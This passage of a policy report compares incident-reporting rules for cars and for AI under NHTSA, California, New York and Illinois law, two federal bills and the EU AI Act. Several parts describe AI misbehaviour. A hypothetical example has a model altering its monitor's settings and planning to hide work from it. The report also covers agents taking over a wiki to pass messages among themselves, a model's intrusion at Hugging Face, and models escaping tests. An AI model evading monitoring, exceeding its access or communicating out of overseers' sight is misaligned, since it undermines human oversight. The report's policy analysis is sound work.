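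Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused because it wants to learn of crashes while the evidence is fresh, and checking reports first would delay them. It estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare a report. If a false report wastes little more than that time and a missed one could hide a dangerous defect, the threshold F/(F + M) is close to zero, where F is the harm from a false report and M is the harm from a missed one.

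The severity threshold is much higher, especially for driver assistance.

| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
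| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would mean more work for companies.

The severity rule can leave out many crashes, as it did with a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars around parking lots by phone. When the agency investigated the feature, it knew of about 100 crashes, mostly into parked cars, garage doors and gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). None involved an injury, an air bag deployment or a tow. Electrek noted that Tesla hadn't reported any such crashes under the order when the investigation opened. If the feature counts as driver assistance, Tesla probably didn't have to report them, however good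 the evidence was.

### Whether the system was on

Under the order, a system was "engaged" if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the time a handover of control takes and for drivers' confusion about whether they or the car are driving. The window also keeps a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off two seconds before impact.

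In Texas, a Tesla driver crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The reporting rule covers a crash like this if Autopilot was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. An editor applying the AI Incident Database's but-for test might well exclude it. A count of crashes with Autopilot engaged therefore doesn't show how many Autopilot caused.

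### One crash on its way to the public file

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using the driver assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash 212 days later, on June 27, 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA's reporting order at that time gave companies one or five days to report serious crashes. But the deadline depends on when the company receives notice, so the date of the crash alone doesn't show that Tesla missed it.

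Under the current order, a fatal crash goes through these steps:

1. The company files a report within five calendar days of receiving notice. If it doesn't know something, it says so and explains why.
2. If it later learns something important, such as that an injured passenger has died, it files an update by the 15th of the following month. It doesn't have to go looking for more information. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of driver assistance crashes.
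3. NHTSA adds the report to a public file, which it updates monthly. It removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.
4. The company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request.

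It is easy to miscount crashes in the resulting file. An update keeps the original report number but appears as a new version, and a second company, such as a supplier, files its own report if it has different information. One crash with one update and a supplier's report would take up three rows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page for the data, explains that the agency links such reports with a shared incident number. The incident number can be wrong or missing if the company left out the vehicle's identification number. If a company doesn't say which type of system was on, NHTSA puts the report in a separate file and leaves it out of its charts.

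Redactions can remove what a reader most wants to know. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three newly identified deaths in the federal records. As the title suggests, the public can't always tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

Incomplete reports can still lead to an investigation. In October 2024, four crashes reported under the order led NHTSA to investigate how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, though the agency needed Tesla's records to find out what the software had done. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, including the one from November 2023. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD had failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or had warned the driver only just before the impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its own analysis suggested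 that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has since moved the case to an engineering analysis, which according to Electrek typically comes before a recall.

### Cars that report their own crashes

NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving. Companies have to report much smaller crashes for automated driving, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The totals therefore don't show which technology is safer.

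Comparisons between companies can be just as misleading. Tesla had reported 40 of the 43 fatal crashes in the register by the time NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting in August 2025, according to *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, which appears to be an unofficial copy of a Verge article. Tesla's systems could be more dangerous than others, its customers could use them more, or the company could find out about more crashes. Some cars send data to the manufacturer immediately after a crash. Other manufacturers hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

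The table shows how far this could distort a comparison, using invented figures for two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 500 million | 100 million |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 500 | 200 |
| Share that the company finds out about | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 450 | 40 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |

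Company A reports 11 times as many crashes as company B, and more than twice as many per mile, although B's system actually crashes at twice the rate. A researcher would need to know what share of its crashes each company finds out about to correct the comparison, and NHTSA doesn't publish that. Lowering the evidence threshold wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with unreported drug reactions.

The order also gives B little reason to fit its cars with better transmitters, because it would then have to report more crashes and would look worse. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized the 2025 version for doing too little about under-reporting.

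Trends have a similar problem because the 2025 version introduced the $1,000 damage limit for some minor crashes and cut duplicate reporting. A company's reports could therefore fall that summer without any change in its driving. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it would make earlier and later reports harder to compare.

### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's cars can send crash data automatically, but its reports have also been unreliable. NHTSA noticed that many of them described crashes from several months earlier or more. It opened an audit on August 19, 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) and announced it two days later (Shepardson, *U.S. probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, 2025). Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed a data collection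 problem, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 reports that it thought might be late (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). One of them also appears in the investigation of FSD's vision, so late reporting may have slowed the search for a safety defect. NHTSA also had information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla might not have passed on, and it asked Tesla for a list of them.

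In a revised letter on October 10, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA dropped its request for that list. It instead asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges something that the company's data doesn't corroborate. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver.

These questions matter because a company that reports a complaint only when its own data confirms it is applying a stricter evidence threshold than NHTSA's. The company's data may often be right, but a car can fail to send any. The same letter includes questions about faults in the cars' communication equipment. In the FSD investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting.

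Tesla answered on November 21. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could learn from them and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA appears not to have announced an outcome. The audit was still open in spring 2026, according to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a post by the car parts seller TParts.

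It is therefore unclear how many of the 123 reports broke the rules. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. If all 123 reports were violations, an average delay of 41 days past the deadline would reach that maximum.

### What mileage adds

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving out mileage makes sense for finding defects, since a single crash can expose a fault in a car with an excellent overall record. But as with the AI Incident Database, nobody can turn the counts into rates without knowing how much the systems were used.

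Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. It covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and finds that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The result depends on the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers, and Waymo has an interest in a high estimate. But the estimate would have to be 5.6 times the true rate to eliminate the difference. If it were twice the true rate, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes (1 − 0.18/0.5). The estimate could also be too low. If it left out a third of human drivers' injury crashes because nobody had reported them, the true reduction would be 88%.

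The comparison is much less informative about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, they would have about 2.7 in 270 million miles. An equally dangerous robotaxi fleet would have a 7% chance of having none, so even zero fatal crashes over that distance would be fairly weak evidence that robotaxis prevent deaths.

Outside researchers can use NHTSA's public file to check some of Waymo's figures. Waymo must report its serious crashes or risk a fine, so researchers can compare the crashes in its analysis with those in the file, but they can't check the mileage or the estimate for human drivers. NHTSA could let them check the mileage by requiring companies to report it under the order, but it decided against this in 2026 because it would change the order's focus and give companies more work.

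## State laws on frontier developers in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to report failures. These laws require more evidence than NHTSA does, since a carmaker must report an alleged crash to NHTSA even if its engineers don't believe it happened. The laws also set a severity threshold so high that few known AI failures would meet it.

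The laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

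### Three reporting duties

The table compares the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The information on New York's fine comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has | Learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred |
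| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| First public totals due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

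The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The official forms must also have a field for whether the company was using the model internally. None of the three laws requires the developer to name the model or attach logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a carmaker must send NHTSA important new information.

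If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. All three states exempt reports from public-records requests, though officials can share them with other parts of government.

The California and Illinois laws give every company that trains a frontier model the same duty to report, but their fines apply only to large frontier developers.

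### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states use the same four categories. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) repeats California's wording almost exactly.

| Category | Harm required | Exception for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | None |
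| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Tests designed to elicit the behavior |

The second category covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

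The severity threshold is much lower for injuries than for financial losses. If a developer lost control of a model, the event would fit the third category if the model broke one person's finger, but none of the first three if it destroyed $900 million worth of business records. A developer with a complete recording of thieves copying its model's weights wouldn't have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt.

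Better evidence therefore wouldn't bring most of the cases described so far into these registers. Anthropic mentioned no injuries or billion-dollar losses from the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. A model's break-in at another company, like the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, would fall outside the first three categories if it caused no injury and less than $1 billion in damage, whether or not it began in a test.

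The exception for tests covers only deception, and only in tests designed to elicit it. Developers often run such tests, and without the exception they might have to report many tests that worked as intended. If a model unexpectedly disabled its monitoring software during a test of its hacking skills, the exception wouldn't apply, and the developer would have to decide whether the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model hurt someone after escaping from any kind of test, the developer would have to report the incident under the third category.

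Deception is also the only category that can include a near miss, because the others require harm.

### The wording New York dropped

New York's first version of the RAISE Act, S6953-B, would have covered many more near misses. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* has the 2025 text, which defined a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
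- theft, escape or unauthorized access to a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

In these four cases, the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the same 72-hour deadline as in the current law. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times as high as in the current law.

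New York's phrase "demonstrable evidence" concerned whether an event proved future danger, not whether the event had happened. A developer could be 99% sure that thieves had copied its model and still argue that the theft didn't increase the risk, because the thieves lacked the computers to run it. Another developer might report the same kind of theft immediately, so New York's count would have depended on how each company interpreted the phrase.

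Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new law repealed the 2025 article and adopted California's categories. Its rules are clearer in most cases, because it is usually easier to establish whether somebody was injured than whether a risk has grown. They also cover smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties instead of 100, and apply to companies that had not spent the $100 million on computing that the 2025 version required.

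A register built on New York's current categories would leave out nearly all near misses. Knowing about a near miss, such as a stolen model that nobody has yet misused or a failed safeguard that an engineer happens to notice, could help other companies prevent a disaster. Harmless events like these made up most of the reports in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cited.

Some near misses may still reach the states in another form. Large frontier developers must send all three states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are also confidential, and the laws don't require officials to include them in the incident totals.

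### Ten days of growing suspicion

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A developer could reasonably read the word as meaning that it has established the facts, since nobody can discover an event that didn't happen. A "reasonable belief" requires less certainty, because it can turn out to be wrong.

Suppose a developer uses a new model to write internal software, and a monitoring program records what the model does. The table shows how the developer's confidence that a critical safety incident has occurred might grow. The percentages are invented.

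| Day | What the developer has learned | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of the monitoring log is missing, perhaps because of a faulty disk | 10% |
| 4 | The model's account changed the monitor's settings just before the gap | 40% |
| 6 | A second log contains the model's plan for hiding dangerous work from the monitor | 75% |
| 10 | Investigators rule out other explanations, and managers formally conclude that it was a critical safety incident | 97% |

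If the facts known on day 6 support a reasonable belief, the report to Illinois is due on day 9. New York's deadline is probably the same. The developer could argue that the "or" in New York's rule lets it wait for its formal determination on day 10, which would move the deadline to day 13. But the reasonable-belief clause would then have very little effect. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also describes the duty as applying whenever developers reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, the report is due on day 25 if discovery means the conclusion on day 10.

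California's deadline is 16 days later than Illinois's. Twelve of those days come from California's longer time limit and four from its stricter trigger. The trigger matters much more in a slow investigation. If managers didn't reach their conclusion until day 66, California's deadline would be day 81, which is 72 days after Illinois's.

California's stricter trigger keeps out some false reports. If investigators found on day 10 that an engineer had secretly changed the settings and written the plan, New York and Illinois would already have a mistaken report and California would not. But a mistaken confidential report mainly takes up some of officials' time. The developer in the example had passed the warning list's threshold of 0.2 by day 4, so even "reasonable belief" may be too strict for an early warning.

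New York could have ended up with a weaker rule. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's description of the changes she had agreed with the legislature, which mentioned only a deadline of 72 hours after a "determination". Under that rule alone, a developer could have postponed its deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Under the final wording, the 72 hours also start when the developer learns enough facts to conclude that an incident occurred, even if its managers refuse to conclude that. However, a developer that had never installed the monitoring program wouldn't have learned those facts.

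### What "reviewed" means in the official totals

In California, a report reaches the public statistics in three steps:

1. A developer or a member of the public submits it through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES is the Office of Emergency Services.
2. The office reviews it. It must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.
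3. Once a year, the office publishes anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed since its last report.

New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. None of the three reporting sections specifies what a review must establish. An official could read the report and file it, call the developer with questions, or examine logs to confirm that the incident happened. A published total could therefore include reports that officials had read but not confirmed.

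Because the office can ignore public reports, the trend in its yearly totals could also be misleading. Suppose California receives 4 reports from developers and 200 from the public in each of two years. In the first year, the office reviews all 4 developer reports and 20 public ones. In the second, it hires more staff and reviews all 4 developer reports and 80 public ones. If it counts every report it reviews, the total rises from 24 to 84, although the number submitted stayed the same. Readers could see what had changed if the office published the number of reports received, reviewed and confirmed, separately for developers and the public.

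Adding the three states' totals together could also count the same incident more than once, because a developer might report it to all three and readers of anonymized totals couldn't match the reports. For the same reason, readers can't use the overlap between the states' lists to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

California's list of required reports showed no filing as of August 2026 under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Cal OES's reporting page has no early figures or criteria for review. If the first report contains no incidents, that could mean that developers had a safe year, that their failures were not severe enough to be reportable, or that they didn't report incidents they should have.

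*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists choices California still has to make, including how to triage incident information (decide which reports officials should handle first). Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. It also gives examples of risks that are no longer hypothetical, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. But SB 53 would require a developer to report either kind of event only if it fell into one of the four categories. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

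The office could triage reports on little evidence and require more before counting them in the statistics, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let it demand logs that would confirm a report. New York's new office can issue regulations, so it may be able to define a review more precisely.

### Liability, false statements and whistleblowers

Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database argues that liability keeps companies from recording harm. A written account of a failure can help both engineers trying to prevent another one and an injured person's lawyer. SB 53 protects reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use as evidence in a lawsuit.

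The fines may be too small to outweigh this fear. Suppose recording an incident makes a company 2 percentage points more likely to lose a $50 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $1 million. If the state has a 10% chance of finding out about an unreported incident, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. New York's original $10 million fine would have raised that to $1 million, equal to the expected cost of recording the incident. The probabilities and the lawsuit amount are invented, but they show why a reporting duty can fail even if its evidence threshold is low.

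California and Illinois have one indirect way to make companies keep records. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They risk a fine if they break a commitment in the framework, such as a promise to log their models' actions, though they can choose to promise less. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of compliance with the framework rules. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law, so an auditor may check how a company looks for incidents without checking whether it reported them all.

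Both states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, which makes it safer for developers to report early, even if they later learn they were wrong. The prohibition doesn't apply to members of the public, who could send the portal an invented story without violating it.

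Employees may be willing to report problems that their company won't. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporting employee every month. In the ten-day example, an employee might have had enough evidence to contact the attorney general on day 6, before the company's reporting period under California law had started.

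SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor in, say, a dismissal. The company, which holds the personnel records, must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied California's reporting channels but not this rule.

New York's current act has no section on whistleblowers, according to the table of contents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). An earlier draft on the Senate's website, S6953-A, would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers.

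California's attorney general will publish separate totals for whistleblower reports, also starting on January 1, 2027. If a company and one of its employees both report the same incident, it could therefore appear in two official counts.

### Two federal bills

Congress is considering a voluntary register with almost no severity threshold. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18, 2026. A revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one.

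The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It doesn't require harm or malicious intent, so a coding agent's tendency to follow folder links out of a test copy could qualify even if nobody had lost a file. NIST would work with companies, researchers and others to write the criteria for including a flaw, so the bill itself sets no evidence threshold. For incidents, it would only have NIST consider a voluntary tracking process and assess whether tracking is worth the cost.

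Congress has not passed a similar bill into law before. The House science committee advanced one in September 2024, according to AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). H.R. 9333 seemed to be waiting for a vote in September 2026, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), would make reporting mandatory and give developers seven days from when they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred. It covers attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access, even if nobody is hurt. It also covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm,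 such as a third party's actions or luck. The AI Incident Database uses a similar rule. The House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

H.R. 9477 addresses the fear of liability. Courts couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could use it to penalize the developer only for breaking the reporting rules. But the protection covers only the report and material created solely to prepare it. An injured person's lawyer could still seek the original logs, so a company that keeps few records to avoid lawsuits would have little reason to keep more.

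A federal law could also remove incidents from state totals. All three state laws provide for developers to meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. H.R. 9477's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's but longer than New York's and Illinois's, so the bill would be more likely to qualify in California. New York requires developers that use this option to send its office copies of their federal reports. California doesn't, so its count could fall to zero because companies had switched to federal reporting.

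## The European Union's reporting duty and proposals for report design

The American state laws apply only to companies that train the largest AI models. The European Union's AI Act also covers more ordinary software, such as a program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, if the law classes it as *high-risk*. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that made it, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider can file a first report before it knows what caused the harm.

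### What counts as a serious incident

An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm. The table combines the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* (official text as of July 27, 2026) with explanations from the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| Harm | Latest deadline | Explanation in the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
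| Death | 10 days | – |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Includes any condition that puts someone in the hospital |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Could be the loss of patient records that nobody can restore |
| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Only large-scale breaches, such as a credit model that excludes people from certain neighborhoods |
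| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Property must become unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of its purchase price |

The deadline drops to two days if the incident is also a *widespread infringement*, roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

Near misses don't count, because harm must have occurred. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably not count either, even if a high-risk system had caused it, because the cloud provider restored the data. The credit model would qualify, but somebody would first have to notice the pattern in its decisions.

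### Likelihood and suspicion

For most serious incidents, the Act requires a provider to report immediately after it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act requires less evidence if somebody has died, because the provider must then report as soon as it *suspects* a link.

The formula F/(F + M) supports this. A false alarm makes about the same work for the authority whatever the harm, but missing a fault that can kill people is worse than missing one that damages property. On the warning list, a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5% (1/21).

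The Act gives no percentage for "reasonable likelihood". The draft guidance uses a but-for test much like the AI Incident Database's. The test is met if it is "more probable" that the harm wouldn't have happened without the system, which an authority could take to mean more than 50%. On that reading, a provider that was 30% sure its software had caused a serious injury could wait for more evidence, but it would have to report if the patient had died.

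The 15-day limit may not settle the matter, because it runs from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the *deployer* (the organization using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it knew about the injury but not yet about an incident. Authorities will probably reject this reading because it would make the limit almost pointless, since a provider that knows its system led to the harm must already report immediately.

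Article 73 also lets a provider submit an incomplete first report if it needs to, followed by a complete one. The draft guidance applies this to doubts about severity as well as cause, so a provider that can't tell within two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should file anyway. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

### Which dates apply

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on September 26 and invited comments until November 7. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version.

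The reporting duty was due to begin in August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2 as the date. But the EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, describes a sixteen-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which would move their start to December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2, 2027, as the start of a related duty for organizations that use certain high-risk systems. Article 73 may formally be in force already, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the delayed rules start.

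### A death in an emergency department

Suppose that in March 2028 a hospital uses an AI tool to decide how urgently patients need a doctor. On March 1 the tool gives low priority to a woman with chest pain, and she dies in the waiting room. The next day, staff notice the low priority and see that a nurse entered the woman's heart rate as 72, which is normal. The nurse may have left the first digit off 172, which would have been alarming.

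Whether Article 73 applies to the death depends on the tool's legal status. If the tool is a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the maker would report the death under the EU's medical-device rules. We assume here that the tool is a high-risk system but not a medical device.

The hospital should tell the provider and the authority on March 2. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* advises deployers to act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for a full investigation or for their lawyers. On March 3 the provider reviews the case and can't exclude a fault in its tool. That is a suspicion, so the provider must file its first report immediately, and no later than March 12, ten days after the hospital became aware. If the hospital had waited until March 8 to tell the provider, the provider might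 have had only four days left.

The possible typing error doesn't excuse the provider from reporting. Under the draft guidance, a system can cause harm indirectly by leading a doctor to a wrong decision. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors", but typing errors are easy to foresee, and on March 3 nobody knows whether there was one.

The table shows how the record should change if the tool turns out to be at fault.

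| Report | What investigators know | The AI's role in the record |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 3 | The tool gave the patient low priority, and the heart rate may be wrong | Suspected |
| Follow-up, March 20 | The heart monitor also stored a rate of 72, so the nurse entered it correctly | Probable |
| Final, May 15 | A software update in February made the tool ignore chest pain, and doctors conclude that earlier treatment would probably have saved her | Contributed to the death |

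Even then, nobody can be certain that she would have survived. Some cases will never get beyond "possible", as with many suspected drug reactions.

If the monitor had stored a rate of 172, the final report should name the typing error as the cause. The register should keep the record and mark the tool's suspected fault as ruled out, so that people can later count how many first reports were wrong. The CVE Program similarly keeps rejected numbers on its list.

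On March 3, the provider may want to undo the February update to protect other patients. Article 73 forbids changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless the provider tells the authority first, so the provider should announce the change in its first report. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so in this example it must act by March 10, ten days before the follow-up report, based only on a suspicion.

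### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes providers' duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The quoted duty sets no deadline in days and doesn't specify how sure a provider must be that its model was involved.

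A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of the Code's deadlines: 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequence. Many near misses would fit that description.

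Article 55 also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because it applies once a model is on the market. California's official form must at least have a field for internal use.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for Article 55 reports. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies a little, though they could still worry that an injured person's lawyer would use the reported facts against them.

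### Reports and requests since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until August 2, 2026. The office can now request documents, examine models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

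OpenAI has filed at least one incident report, after its agents took over an abandoned German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on September 7 that the report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the standard of "without undue delay". OpenAI had admitted the event, but its severity was unclear because nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm.

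OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Lawyers also disagree about when the duty applies to models that escape from tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be.

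In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reported that by late November the Commission was asking the companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, so it evidently didn't think the reports it had received were a complete count.

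The reports also depend on providers noticing their own failures. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the German wiki. By August the Commission had created confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). An open letter described by Uuk calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare.

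### Forms with room for doubt

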